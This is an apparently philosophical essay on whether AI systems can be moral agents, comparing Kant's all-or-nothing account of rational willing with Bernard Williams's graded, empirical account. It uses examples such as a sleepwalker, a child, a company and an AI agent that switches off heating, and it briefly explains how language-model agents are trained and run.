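# Can AI systems be moral agents? Kant's rational capacity and Williams's degrees of control

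## What a moral agent is, and two accounts of what makes one

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Ordinary adults are the standard example. A swindler is as much a moral agent as a nurse, because both can understand what morality requires and either act on it or fail to. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, contrast moral agents with a bear that takes food from campers. The bear has a purpose and responds to its surroundings, but it does not deserve blame for theft, because moral requirements do not apply to it.

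A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. The bear is a moral patient, since anyone who tortured it for fun would wrong it. Infants are patients without being agents, and most adults are both. Philosophers dispute whether anything could be an agent without being a patient. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Formosa and colleagues quote, dismissed the idea in 2004 as "utterly unrealistic". The international relations scholar Toni Erskine thinks such agents are common. She argues in *AI and the future of IR* (2024) that states and companies have duties and can deserve blame, but that they feel nothing and nobody owes them anything for their own sake. If she is right, a machine could have duties to people without people having any duties to it. Whether a machine could be a patient depends largely on whether it could be conscious, which is a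 separate question from whether it could be an agent.

### Three senses of "responsible"

The definition of a moral agent depends on the word "responsible", which people use in three ways. Often it means only that something caused an outcome, as when a storm is responsible for a power cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but that doesn't establish that she deserves blame. A small child who flipped the same switch would deserve none.

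In 1996, the American philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two further senses of responsibility, attributability and accountability. As Levy summarizes Watson's view in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to a person if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. If a colleague ignores your greeting because he despises you, the act is attributable to him, but not if he didn't hear you. A person is accountable for an act if others may fairly blame or sanction her for it.

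Watson kept the two apart because some people act cruelly from values they really hold, after an upbringing that made it overwhelmingly hard to acquire better ones. The cruelty is theirs and shows something true about them, but it may still be unfair to blame them fully. Attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon disagree. They hold that once an act is attributable to someone, nothing more is needed for blame.

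Moral agency, as defined above, means being the kind of thing that can be held accountable, whether or not it is to blame for a particular act. Erskine gives the example of a soldier forced at gunpoint to shoot a civilian. We might excuse the soldier, but we would still consider her a moral agent. A bear needs no excuse for what it does because it isn't the kind of thing that can be blamed.

### What grounds the standing

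Most of ethics is about which acts are right, but we can also ask what feature of a being makes right and wrong apply to its conduct at all. That feature is the ground of moral agency. Campers may agree that taking other people's food is theft and still be unable to explain why a bear that takes theirs is not a thief.

On a traditional account, a moral agent can grasp the considerations that bear on its action and can direct its own behaviour. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds these two abilities in the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and traces them back at least to Aristotle. But people have both abilities to very different degrees. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, raises the resulting problem for moral status in general, asking why we should treat humans as equals if they possess the property that gives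 them their status to unequal degrees. Three positions on moral agency deal with this variation in different ways.

On Immanuel Kant's transcendental account, moral agency rests on a capacity for free rational willing. Kant holds that nobody could observe or measure this capacity, but that we must presuppose it for morality to be possible. A being has it entirely or not at all, so no agent has more of it than another.

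The graded account comes from Bernard Williams, who argued in *The Idea of Equality* (1962, reprinted 2005) that the concept of a moral agent must have an empirical basis. On this account we judge moral agency by a being's control, intention and understanding, all of which come in degrees. Williams was writing about equality among people, so applying the account to machines is an inference from his essay.

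On the threshold view, abilities vary by degree but everyone above a minimum has the same moral standing, much as drivers who pass the test with different marks all get the same licence. Philosophers call this kind of property a range property, which Floris defines as the binary property of having some scalar properties within a specific range. The term comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where the property that interested him was having a sense of justice, according to the abstract of Jeremy Waldron's University of Edinburgh lecture *Looking for a range property*. Rawls wanted to know who is entitled to equal justice, so using the idea to decide who can be blamed extends it beyond his purpose.

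### How an AI agent is made and run

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that carries out tasks in several steps with little human input. The language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers. Chai and Railton stress in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) that engineers do not write rules for such a model to follow. Instead, a generic learning algorithm runs over an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. After this stage, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage but is not yet much use as an assistant.

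Developers then train the model further on how to behave. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the training shifts it towards the ones they prefer. As *Teaching Claude why* (2026) explains, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since added training on documents in keeping with its written "constitution", on conversations that contain good answers to difficult questions, and on a varied set of environments. The constitution, published as *Claude's Constitution*, describes at length the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for the model. Anthropic warns in the preface that the training is difficult and the model's behaviour may not always match the text.

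The preface also explains why a document about software uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because human writing plays such a large part in its training. This training is also an ordinary explanation for a model's fluent talk of duty or regret, whatever else may be true of the model.

Once the model is in use, its input includes instructions from the developer, from the business that has built a product on the model (which Anthropic calls the operator) and from the person using the product. The software around the model turns it into an agent. This software treats parts of the model's text as commands, for instance to search the web or run a program, and feeds the results back in. The model then produces more text in light of the results, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Chai and Railton give the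 example of an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, it might look up show times and reviews, take account of preferences stored from earlier exchanges, and pay. The agent works out the intermediate steps, but the user set the goal, and Chai and Railton note that for now people set most of the end goals of such systems.

### Two vocabularies

Engineers call AI systems agents, and often autonomous, without meaning that anyone could blame the systems for what they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "AI agents" to mean systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Formosa and colleagues call a self-driving car autonomous because, unlike a remote-controlled car, it doesn't need a person to steer it from moment to moment. Erskine's example of an autonomous system is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming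 missiles and can search for, track and engage a target by itself.

In philosophy, autonomy means self-government. For Kant, the will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law. More recent writers ask whether a person's values are her own and whether she can examine and revise them. A driverless taxi selects its route, but it does not consider whether carrying passengers is worth doing. Erskine calls this the difference between reactive and reflexive autonomy, and she thinks a moral agent needs the reflexive kind.

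Even philosophers use the word "agent" more loosely. Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile across seven capacities, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning from feedback. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little of these capacities, while a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has a little more. The philosopher Jeff Sebo offered a coarser scale at a symposium in May 2026, recorded in Facal (2026), *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. He distinguished minimal agency, which is goal-directed and adaptive; intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions; and rational agency, which adds the ability to revise those beliefs and desires in light of reasons. Another speaker, Anandi Hattiangadi, denied that present language models are agents in any meaningful sense because, in her view, they have no beliefs or desires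 and only reproduce patterns in their data.

Formosa and colleagues also deny that present systems have even basic agency, partly because, they argue, these systems work within "pre-programmed objectives". That phrase poorly describes language models, which learn most of what they do from data. The point that other people supply the goals is harder to dismiss, but it counts more against Sebo's higher levels than against the minimal one. Either way, whether a product is an "autonomous agent" in the engineer's sense doesn't settle its moral standing.

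### Six cases

Suppose that on a freezing night the heating in an empty flat goes off, the pipes burst, and water ruins the flat below. Any of six things might have turned the heating off. Whichever did would be causally responsible for the damage, and we can use the two accounts to judge whether it would also be morally responsible.

An adult who did it to spite the neighbour downstairs is an easy case on any account. She knew that frost can damage pipes, intended the damage, and could have left the dial alone. Kantians would even see blaming her as a form of respect because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame*, their approach holds that blaming her treats her as having chosen her deed and recognises her dignity as a rational agent.

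It is about as easy to see that a faulty thermostat is not a moral agent, because it reacts to temperature in a fixed way and understands nothing. Defenders of the graded account only have to add that a trace of control without any understanding amounts to no moral agency, rather than a very small amount.

Suppose instead that a sleepwalker turned the dial. During the episode he meets neither of the conditions that Lacey takes from Hart, so on the graded account he deserves no blame, because he had no rational control and no intention to do damage. The threshold view must also say that he keeps his standing but has an excuse for that night. The case is harder for the transcendental account. If he has the capacity for free rational willing at all, he has all of it, asleep or awake, so a defender must explain why this movement of his hand was not his deed, and the obvious explanation, that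 he was asleep, is empirical.

If a ten-year-old did it in a temper, knowing that the flat would get cold but only vaguely aware of what cold does to pipes, most people would blame her somewhat, but less than the adult, as the graded account predicts. The transcendental account doesn't allow for partial agency, so its defenders must either find some other reason for blaming her less or say that she is not yet an agent, in which case she must at some point become one all at once. Defenders of the threshold view have difficulty saying where the line falls, and why a child just short of it should differ in standing from one just past it.

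The accounts divide differently over the energy company that cut off the supply under a policy no single employee chose. Erskine counts most companies as moral agents because they have an identity beyond that of their members, procedures for making and reviewing decisions, and the means to carry them out. Hers is a threshold view, and she sets the threshold low on purpose because adults are themselves only imperfectly rational. On the graded account, we can also examine, for example, what the company's records contained and whether its procedures could have caught the mistake, but it is unclear whose understanding counts when one department knew about the frost and another knew the flat was empty. The case is hardest to settle on the transcendental account, where the question is whether the company has any rational will besides those of its employees.

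In the last case, an AI agent instructed to reduce the building's heating bill sent the command to switch off the heating in the empty flat. This case is hard for everyone, but the graded account at least makes it clear that we should look for whether the weather forecast influenced the command, and whether the system would have acted differently if its instructions had mentioned the pipes. Finding out takes experiments. Asking the system is a poor substitute, because a model trained on human writing can produce a human-sounding explanation whether or not it is true.

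Defenders of the threshold view need the same evidence and a minimum to compare it with. Erskine's minimum is that a machine can evaluate and revise the code that guides it and act for its own reasons. She judges that no machine can do this yet. At the symposium, Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who also did not choose the biology and upbringing that shaped them. On the transcendental account, the capacity that matters cannot be observed, so the system's records could not show whether the system has it.

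## Kant: rational agency as a capacity outside experience

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) developed the transcendental account over several books. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that free will is at least possible, even though everything we can observe has a cause. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that rational beings must think of themselves as free and that morality therefore binds them. He replaced part of that argument in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788).

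Kant looked outside experience for the source of moral obligation because he thought moral requirements bind every rational being, whatever that being wants. He distinguishes them from hypothetical imperatives, which depend on what a person wants. If you are told not to lie because you want to keep your good name, you can ignore the advice if you don't care about your name. A categorical imperative, such as "you ought not to lie", has no such condition. Kant adds that this command is valid "not merely for human beings", since any other rational beings would have to heed it too. By observing people we could learn what they tend to want and which rules help them get it, but we could never learn that a rule holds for every rational being without exception. Kant therefore concludes that obligation has its source in reason and not in human nature.

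We also can't observe people's motives. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper acts honestly, but honesty is good for trade, and we can't tell from his prices whether he would stay honest if it cost him money. He may not know either. Kant thinks even the most searching self-examination cannot rule out a hidden selfish motive behind an apparently dutiful act, so nobody can be certain that any particular act was done purely from duty. He thinks this uncertainty doesn't change what duty requires, so friends would owe each other sincerity even if there had never been a sincere friend.

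### From principles to freedom

Kant says that everything in nature behaves according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. A dropped cup falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of that law. A woman who returns a borrowed book because borrowers ought to return things acts on a principle she has in mind. Kant calls the power to act in this way a will. Since getting from a principle to an action takes reasoning, he treats the will as practical reason.

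A maxim is the principle someone acts on. On Kant's view, a maxim is morally acceptable only if the person could also will it as a law for everyone. Kant gives the example of a man who holds money for an owner who has died and left no record of the deposit. The man's maxim is to enrich himself by every safe means, and keeping the money would be safe. But if the law let anyone deny a deposit that nobody could prove, people would soon stop making deposits, so the maxim could not hold as a law for everyone.

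In the last part of the *Groundwork*, Kant connects this test with freedom. A will is a kind of cause, because it brings about actions. It is free if it can act without anything foreign to it determining what it does, and Kant counts even a person's own inclinations as foreign, since they come from nature. But a cause that followed no law would produce its effects at random, and Kant thinks a random will is absurd. A free will must therefore have a law, and it must give that law to itself, because otherwise something else would determine it. Kant calls this autonomy. Since the law can't direct the will towards any particular object of desire, it can only require that the will's maxims be fit to serve as laws for everyone, which is the moral law. Kant concludes that a free will is the same thing as a will under moral laws.

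Kant holds that a free will is a will under moral laws, by which he means that moral laws bind it, even if it doesn't always comply with them. If a free will always complied, wrongdoers would be unfree and nobody could blame them. Even a hardened scoundrel, he says, recognises the authority of the law he breaks. A more serious difficulty is that Kant moves quickly from a law that the will gives itself to a law fit for everyone. A person might decide, as a matter of principle, to do whatever she most wants. Kant would say that her desires then supply the law. She could reply that she chose to follow them, and that choosing to follow a desire is different from giving way to it.

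Even if the argument works, it establishes only that morality binds us if we are free. Kant then argues that a rational being can act only under the idea of its own freedom. Suppose you discover that you believe a bridge is safe only because a hypnotist told you so. You can no longer regard the belief as your own conclusion, and you would want to look at the bridge again. Kant thinks reasoning about what to do works the same way. Someone deciding what to do has to regard the decision as her own and not as the effect of an outside influence. The laws that would bind a free being also bind any being that can act only on the assumption that it is free. Kant says such a being is free for practical purposes, and he leaves open the theoretical question of whether we are free.

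Kant then worries that he has argued in a circle. Perhaps we call ourselves free only because we already think morality binds us, and then say it binds us because we are free. To escape the circle, he turns to the distinction in the *Critique of Pure Reason* between things as they appear to us and things as they are in themselves. We know only appearances, even when we observe our own thoughts and feelings. But Kant argues that reasoning is something we do rather than something that happens to us, so a rational being must also count herself as belonging to a "world of understanding" behind the appearances.

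Kant thinks a person can consider her actions from two standpoints. As part of the world that the senses reveal, she acts from desires governed by natural laws. As an intelligence, she is subject only to laws of reason. The moral law takes the form of an "ought" for us because we have both reason and desires. It would not take that form for a being with reason alone, which would always act rightly, or for a being with desires alone, which would have no duties.

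Kant doesn't claim to explain how freedom is possible, because he thinks explaining something means bringing it under laws of nature, and a free will falls outside those laws. Yost (2016), in *Kant's Demonstration of Free Will, Or, How to Do Things with Concepts*, finds a gap in Kant's argument. Even if using rational principles to think about the world puts us in the world of understanding, it doesn't follow that those principles can move us to act without also serving some desire. A person might work out what morality requires as she would work out a sum, and then do it only when it suited her.

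### The fact of reason

In 1788 Kant reversed the argument and reasoned from the moral law to freedom. He held that we cannot start from freedom, because we aren't directly conscious of it and experience acquaints us only with causes and effects. But we are directly conscious of the moral law as soon as we ask ourselves what principle to act on. In his view, we know we are free through the moral law, which freedom makes possible.

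Kant imagines a man who claims that his lust is irresistible. The man would obviously resist it if he knew he would be hanged as soon as he had finished. This shows only that one strong desire can defeat another. But suppose his ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honourable man. He may not be sure that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could. Kant says he judges this "because he is conscious that he ought". Few desires are stronger than the desire to live, so if the man can refuse, it seems that he can act on something other than his desires.

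Kant calls our consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason". It isn't an empirical fact, like the fact that most people disapprove of perjury, and we can't derive it from anything more basic, such as prior knowledge that we are free. He thinks ordinary people show this consciousness in how they judge themselves. Someone who loses at cards may be annoyed at his stupidity, but someone who wins by cheating has to despise himself even though he has gained money, so he must be judging himself by something other than his own advantage.

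Schönecker argues in *Why There Is No Fact of Reason in the Groundwork* that Kant's doctrine of the fact of reason is a theory of what justifies us in believing that the moral law binds us, and that it replaces the proof Kant attempted in the *Groundwork* (1785). The justification is immediate, and on Schönecker's reading we receive it through a feeling, respect for the law. Dieter Henrich influentially held that the *Groundwork* already contains the doctrine. If Schönecker is right, Kant stopped trying to derive the authority of morality from anything else, and our justification for accepting that authority depends heavily on whether we can trust our sense of obligation.

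Many critics think our sense of obligation can't show that we are free. On the usual reading of Kant's argument, which Yost sets out, we are aware that we ought to obey the moral law; if we ought to obey it, we can; and to be able to obey it is to be free. Critics object that if we are not free, our sense of obligation is an illusion, so Kant can't use it to establish our freedom. The argument would also do little to reassure someone who fears that she is incapable of acting morally, since it tells her that she can because she ought. Arthur Schopenhauer accused Kant of begging the question outrageously, and Allen Wood has written of "moralistic bluster".

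Yost defends Kant by arguing that he only has to convince someone who takes morality seriously but suspects that her desires always decide what she does in the end. Kant refers determinists to the *Critique of Pure Reason*, and he isn't trying to win over people who want a proof of morality from non-moral premises. Yost argues that the
 person Kant is addressing needs a practical demonstration, in which she proves that something exists by bringing it into existence. She cannot create her capacity for freedom, because if she lacked it she could do nothing to acquire it. But she can make the moral law the rule by which she chooses her other principles. Acting morally is acting freely, so in doing this she uses the capacity and proves that she has it, much as someone proves that she can swim by swimming. She might still worry that she would need a desire to carry out her decision. Yost answers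 that practical judgements can themselves produce the feeling that moves us to act.

This is better than merely asserting that we are free, but it won't persuade everyone. Yost takes Kant's analysis of morality for granted, and a determinist could watch the woman keep a promise against her own interests and attribute it to her upbringing. Unlike swimming, acting from duty is something bystanders cannot see, by Kant's own account, so the demonstration is available only to the person who carries it out. Yost says that any theoretical proof the woman later gives of her own freedom will depend on this demonstration.

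### Why inner causes are not enough

Kant defines transcendental freedom as "a faculty of absolutely beginning a state" (*Critique of Pure Reason*, quoted in Saunders, *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*). A being with this freedom can start a series of events without earlier causes determining it to do so. Kant thinks we could never observe this, because we can only experience an event as following from earlier ones.

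Elsewhere in the same book, Kant writes that we know practical freedom through experience, for instance when we resist an impulse for the sake of a more distant good. In *On the Role of Freedom in Kant's (Moral) Philosophy*, Geismann argues that Kant never conceived of freedom as part of nature, and that this passage doesn't concede that freedom is empirical, although it appears to.

A more modest view is that people act freely when their actions come from their own thoughts and desires and nobody is forcing them. Philosophers now call this compatibilism, because it holds that an action can be free even if earlier events fully caused it. Kant calls it a "wretched subterfuge". He argues that if my action follows necessarily from past events, then I can't control it now, because I can't control the past. This is true even if some of those events were my own thoughts, since they also had causes,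 going back to a time before I could do anything about them. We say that a clock moves freely when nobody is pushing its hands. If our freedom were of that sort, Kant says, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat, which "when once it is wound up, accomplishes its motions of itself".

Compatibilists can reply that a turnspit doesn't consider whether to turn. Someone who weighs reasons, and would have acted differently if the reasons had been different, has a kind of control that a turnspit lacks, and perhaps blame requires nothing more. Kant would answer that unless she is the source of her weighing, it is as mechanical as the turnspit's motion. They disagree about whether a responsible person has to be the ultimate source of what she does.

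Kant's evidence that a wrongdoer could have acted otherwise comes from conscience. A man may explain a wrong he did by bad habits that crept up on him, yet still be unable to stop blaming himself, provided he knows that he was in his senses at the time. He may feel remorse decades later, when it can't undo anything. This is good evidence of how guilt feels, but the man could be mistaken in thinking that he was able to act otherwise. The condition that he was in his senses is also awkward for Kant, who places rational agency outside experience, because other people can often observe whether a man is in his senses.

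Kant holds that every event in nature has a cause, including every human action. He reconciles this with freedom by distinguishing an agent's empirical character from her intelligible character. Her empirical character is the pattern in her conduct that others can observe and explain by her temperament, upbringing and circumstances. Her intelligible character is whatever grounds that pattern in her as she is in herself. It is outside time, and nothing in her history determines it. When a man steals, his theft is a necessary result of earlier events if we consider him as he appears, yet he could have refrained if we consider him as he is in himself. Kant takes the same view of a malicious lie in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, however well we can explain it. Saunders, following the Kant scholar Eric Watkins, stresses that things in themselves ground what we observe, and not the reverse.

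Kant concludes that if we knew all of a man's motives and everything that could influence them, we could calculate his conduct "with as great certainty as a lunar or solar eclipse", and he would still be free. We could do this because his empirical character is perfectly regular. But Kant holds that this whole character expresses his freedom, so he is no less the author of his actions when we can predict them. In a somewhat similar way, you may be sure that an honest friend will hand in a wallet she has found without supposing that she is unable to keep it.

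The drawback of this solution is that it requires a choice made outside time. Kant says that a man makes his own character, but the man can't have done so on any particular day, or before he first acted, because his intelligible character has no before or after. Kant concedes that his proposal "involves great difficulty", and asks whether anyone has a solution that is easier to understand.

### A real cause or a point of view

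Kant's readers disagree about how literally to take this account. On the reading that Saunders takes from Watkins, agents in themselves really do cause their actions, although nobody could observe them doing so. Much in *The Critique of Practical Reason* supports this reading. Kant writes there that "freedom actually exists", and that a wrongdoer imputes his conduct to himself as a cause independent of the senses.

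The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends a different reading, on which freedom belongs to the standpoint of anyone who deliberates. Suppose a psychologist has predicted what you will order for lunch and sealed the answer in an envelope. Even if her prediction is perfect, you still have to choose, and to choose you have to treat the matter as open. On this reading, to regard yourself as free is to take up the position of someone who has a decision to make. You needn't believe in a hidden cause that the psychologist has missed. The *Groundwork* gives this reading more support. Kant says there that the world of understanding is only a standpoint we have to adopt to think of ourselves as acting on reason, and that it is enough for his purposes if rational beings presuppose their freedom when they act.

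Korsgaard's reading requires us to believe much less about what lies behind appearances, and it suggests another answer to the charge of begging the question. Yost places her among the constructivists, who hold that anyone who reasons about what to do has implicitly accepted the moral law, because it is part of the basic norms of practical reasoning. If so, a person can reach the moral law without starting from a sense of moral obligation. But Yost objects that constructivists must then show that the moral law is the fundamental norm of all practical reasoning, including a burglar's. He also thinks they cannot adequately explain how moral judgements move people to act.

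The two readings have different implications for blame. If freedom is a real cause outside experience, then when we blame someone, we claim something about her that no evidence could confirm or refute. If freedom is a standpoint, it is easy to see why you must think of yourself as free when you decide, but harder to see why you must think the same of other people, since you don't make their decisions.

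Defenders of the standpoint reading can say that when we make agreements with people, argue with them or resent what they have done, we treat them as deciding for themselves rather than merely predicting what they will do. This plausibly describes what we do when we blame someone. But Kant seems to have wanted something stronger. He denies that actions can be imputed to people unless they really have transcendental freedom, and on this point the real-cause reading fits him better.

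### Persons

*Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797) defines a person as a subject to whom we can impute actions. For Kant, imputing an action to someone means judging her to be its author and answerable for it. A swindler is a person in this sense, while a thing, such as a turnspit, is whatever we cannot impute anything to. The freedom of a rational being under moral laws makes someone a person in this moral sense. Awareness of herself as the same individual from one day to the next, which Kant counts as merely psychological, isn't enough.

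Kant had already distinguished things from persons in the *Groundwork*, in a sentence that Ware, in *The Concept of Persons in Kant and Fichte*, quotes at the start of his chapter. Kant says there that things have only relative worth, as means, whereas rational beings are called persons because their nature marks them out as ends in themselves. So the capacity that makes someone answerable for what she does also makes it wrong for others to use her merely as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant thought that the self-governing reason in each person gave decisive grounds for regarding everyone as equal in worth. His account therefore rules out moral agents that are not also moral patients, which is what Erskine takes companies to be.

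Kant begins the *Groundwork* by observing that cleverness, courage and self-control can all serve evil ends, and that a cool head makes a villain more dangerous. These qualities are partly gifts of nature, and people receive them in very unequal shares, but the worth of a good will doesn't depend on talent or success. Kant says that even if a "stepmotherly nature" had left someone unable to achieve anything she set out to do, her good will would still shine like a jewel.

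She can also do what is morally required, whatever her gifts. Becoming rich or happy would take abilities and luck that many people lack, but to act morally she needs only to act on the right maxim, which Kant says is "always in everyone's power". He also thinks that she does not have to be clever to know what the right maxim is, because the most ordinary understanding is enough. It is hard to accept that this last claim is true of everyone we would call rational, and it sounds like something we could test.

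In these passages Kant mostly assumes that the capacity is equal, rather than explaining why it must be. The capacity could lie outside experience and still be unequal, because something unobservable might vary in ways that we could never detect. A better reason is that transcendental freedom doesn't come in degrees. Either earlier causes fix what someone does, or she can begin a new series of events. The moral law doesn't allow for degrees either, because if it binds her at all, she can comply with it.

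People differ in how well they use the capacity. Kant describes virtue as steady progress towards a holiness that no finite being attains, and some people are further along than others. But someone who has hardly started is as much a moral agent as a saint, which is why we can reproach her for her lack of progress.

Kant writes that the moral law applies to all beings that have reason and a will. He includes God, though God has no inclination to break the law and therefore no duties. If we began from human nature, he thinks, we could arrive only at rules for humans. On this view, whether any being, including a machine, is a moral agent depends on whether it has a rational will, not on its species. In his examples of the thief, the liar and the man whom the ruler threatens with the gallows, Kant assumes that a sane adult has one.

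## Williams's argument that moral agency needs an empirical basis

Kant's examples concern sane adults, and other people can observe whether someone is sane. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), an English philosopher, based an objection to Kant on observable facts like this in "The Idea of Equality", in his collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). The essay is mainly about politics. Reformers often say that we should treat people as equals because they already are equals, and Williams asks in what respect they are. People plainly differ in skill, intelligence, strength and virtue. If the reformers mean only that everyone is human, they seem to be stating a platitude.

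Williams starts with the traits that make people moral patients. Everyone can feel pain, wants affection, and doesn't want to be merely the instrument of someone else's will. He thinks these facts are worth stating because ruling groups have often ignored them about some people while being fully aware of them in others. In a section called "Moral capacities", he then asks whether people are also equal as moral agents.

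### Kant's "very high price"

Some philosophers have held that people are equally capable of virtue, even though they are plainly unequal at weight lifting or calculus. Williams replies that it is hard to identify a purely moral ability. Intelligence, sympathy and determination help people to live well, but also help them do other things. A woman who can tell what a grieving friend needs to hear can probably also tell what will persuade a customer. We readily accept that people differ in these abilities at work, and it would be odd if they didn't also differ in them when dealing with moral questions. Aristotle, among others, accepted that they do.

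Many people find this conclusion outrageous because, if virtue depends on natural gifts, the highest kind of worth a person can achieve depends partly on luck. Kant also observed that the same gifts can serve evil ends. Williams finds this objection in many religions and credits Kant with its purest form in philosophy. He also thinks readers of Kant should give as much weight to the Kingdom of Ends, Kant's ideal community of rational beings who make and obey the moral law together, as to duty. In that community, we may admire people unequally for their unequal talents, but we owe them all the same respect as rational agents.

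Williams grants that Kant's view is very consistent, but says that this consistency comes at "a very high price". If moral worth can't depend on anything distributed unequally by luck, neither can being a rational agent. Kant therefore has to make rational agency a transcendental characteristic, which means that our reason for respecting a person can't be anything we could find out about her. Williams compares this with the Christian idea that we owe everyone respect as children of God. Kant's version is secular, but Williams thinks it is just as metaphysical.

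### The argument from responsibility

The comparison with religion won't trouble anyone who is comfortable with Kant's metaphysics, and Williams mentions the general difficulties of transcendental ideas only in passing. He relies instead on what he calls an "obstinate fact", that the concepts of moral agency and responsibility "do and must have an empirical basis". His argument takes up only a few sentences, and we can set it out in four steps:

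1. Holding people responsible for their actions is the central case of treating them as moral agents.
2. Empirical facts help to settle whether someone is responsible for an action.
3. The answers come in degrees, because people have different degrees of responsibility and different degrees of rational control over what they do.
4. If we don't treat people as equally responsible, not much remains of their equality as moral agents.

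Suppose three drivers each knock down a cyclist. One was showing off, one had brakes that failed without warning, and one was in the early stages of dementia and confused the pedals. To decide how much to blame them, we would ask about the second driver's car and the third driver's medical history. We would probably blame the first driver fully, the second not at all, and the third only a little. A Kantian could still say that all three are equal as moral agents. Williams calls this claim "empty" rather than false, because it seems to make no difference to how we treat any of them.

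Williams says only that holding people responsible is "presumably" the central case of treating them as moral agents, and one could question this. We also treat people as moral agents when we accept their promises, ask for their consent or argue with them about what is right, and we do so whether they are clever or slow-witted. But these practices seem to depend on responsibility. A promise isn't worth much if nobody can hold the promisor to it. *A Defense of Basic Equality* (Lipshitz 2018) argues similarly that only someone who can be responsible for consenting can meaningfully consent. Lipshitz accepts this premise but rejects Williams's conclusion.

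### Evidence and degrees

Williams claims that we must judge moral agency on evidence and that it comes in degrees. He joins these claims with "moreover", but each needs its own support, because we can accept the first and reject the second. A laboratory test can show whether someone has blood group O, but nobody has it to a greater degree than anyone else. Similarly, we might discover who has moral agency by observing people, even if everyone who has it has it equally.

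Williams's case for the first claim is strong but not quite complete. Evidence could bear on responsibility even if moral agency didn't consist in anything observable. A fever, for example, is evidence of an infection without being the infection itself. A Kantian could likewise say that being awake and sane is only a sign that someone's rational will is at work. But doctors can check whether fever goes with infection, because they can also look for the bacteria. If free rational willing is unobservable, nobody can check whether sanity goes with it, so the Kantian has no way of knowing that sanity is a sign of it.

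The second claim is harder to support. We blame people to different degrees, but that might not be because some people are more fully moral agents than others.

### A capacity and its exercise

A Kantian will naturally say that everyone has the same capacity and that only their use of it varies. A pianist who plays badly when drunk hasn't lost the ability she showed at last week's concert. In the same way, a man who gives in to a temptation his friend resists may have as much power to resist as his friend, but have failed to use it. Later Kantians have tried to allow for degrees of responsibility in this way.

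The reply depends on what we mean by "capacity". Dean (2021), in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, points out that the word has two meanings. It can mean a potential that may never be realised, as when we say that a student has the capacity to become an excellent philosopher, or an ability already developed and shown, as when we say that a colleague has the capacity to write a lot of excellent papers. Kant's German word *Fähigkeit* has the same two meanings.

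Dean discusses the view, held by many philosophers, that we must respect everyone because everyone has a capacity for reason or morality. If "capacity" means a mere potential, he grants that everyone may have it, but he doubts that it deserves such deep respect when its owner does little or nothing to fulfil it. Normally, the right response to potential is to help people realise it. A professor who sees that a student could be a brilliant physicist should encourage her, but doesn't acquire a whole system of other duties towards her. If "capacity" means a developed ability, it is more impressive, but some people don't have it. For example, some never learn to notice when a situation raises a moral question.

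Dean thinks that even very good philosophers switch between the two meanings, because they need something that is both universal and important. One of his examples is Christine Korsgaard, who argues that our goals have value because we choose them rationally. She adds that immoral goals aren't good, which suggests that only choice guided by morality has unconditional value. Yet she concludes that the capacity for a good will is enough, whether or not a person ever realises it.

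Dean's point also applies to responsibility, though he doesn't apply it there himself. Unrealised potential does even less to justify blame than to justify respect. A baby has the potential to understand why lying is wrong, but nobody blames a baby for anything. To blame someone, we must think she was able to do better at the time. We can test for that ability, at least roughly, and people have it to different degrees. So if by rational capacity the Kantian means potential, everyone may well have it, but it doesn't help us decide whom to blame. If she means developed ability, she has conceded most of what Williams wanted.

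She could answer that she means neither, and that Kant's capacity is a power every rational being has in full, however little of it shows in that being's behaviour. This answer is consistent, but it only restates the transcendental view and doesn't address the charge that such a power makes no difference to how we treat anyone.

### Excuses and exemptions

Lipshitz has a better reply to Williams, which doesn't depend on anything unobservable. Philosophers distinguish excuses from exemptions. Like Erskine's soldier, someone who mistakes petrol for water and lets you drink it has an excuse, which reduces his blame but not his moral agency. An exemption applies when someone is generally less able to understand moral demands and act on them, as young children and insane people are. Being drunk or under severe stress can exempt people temporarily.

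Only exemptions indicate a difference in moral agency. Of the three drivers, the one whose brakes failed has an excuse, and the one with dementia has at least a partial exemption. Lipshitz therefore calls Williams's inference "too quick". Williams is right that responsibility comes in degrees, but some of that variation is unrelated to what kind of agent a person is. To show that two people are unequal as moral agents, he would have to compare cases where the excuses are the same and only the abilities that make someone an agent differ.

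Lipshitz tries this with a series of cases. Susie, who is 25 and of normal intelligence, notices that a stranger has left her purse behind. She could catch up with the woman, but she is in a slight hurry and does nothing. We would blame Susie for this, but we would blame a 12-year-old less, and a 9-year-old less still. We would also make allowances for an adult with a mild cognitive disability, and greater ones if the disability were moderate. So moral agency varies with age and intelligence, up to a point.

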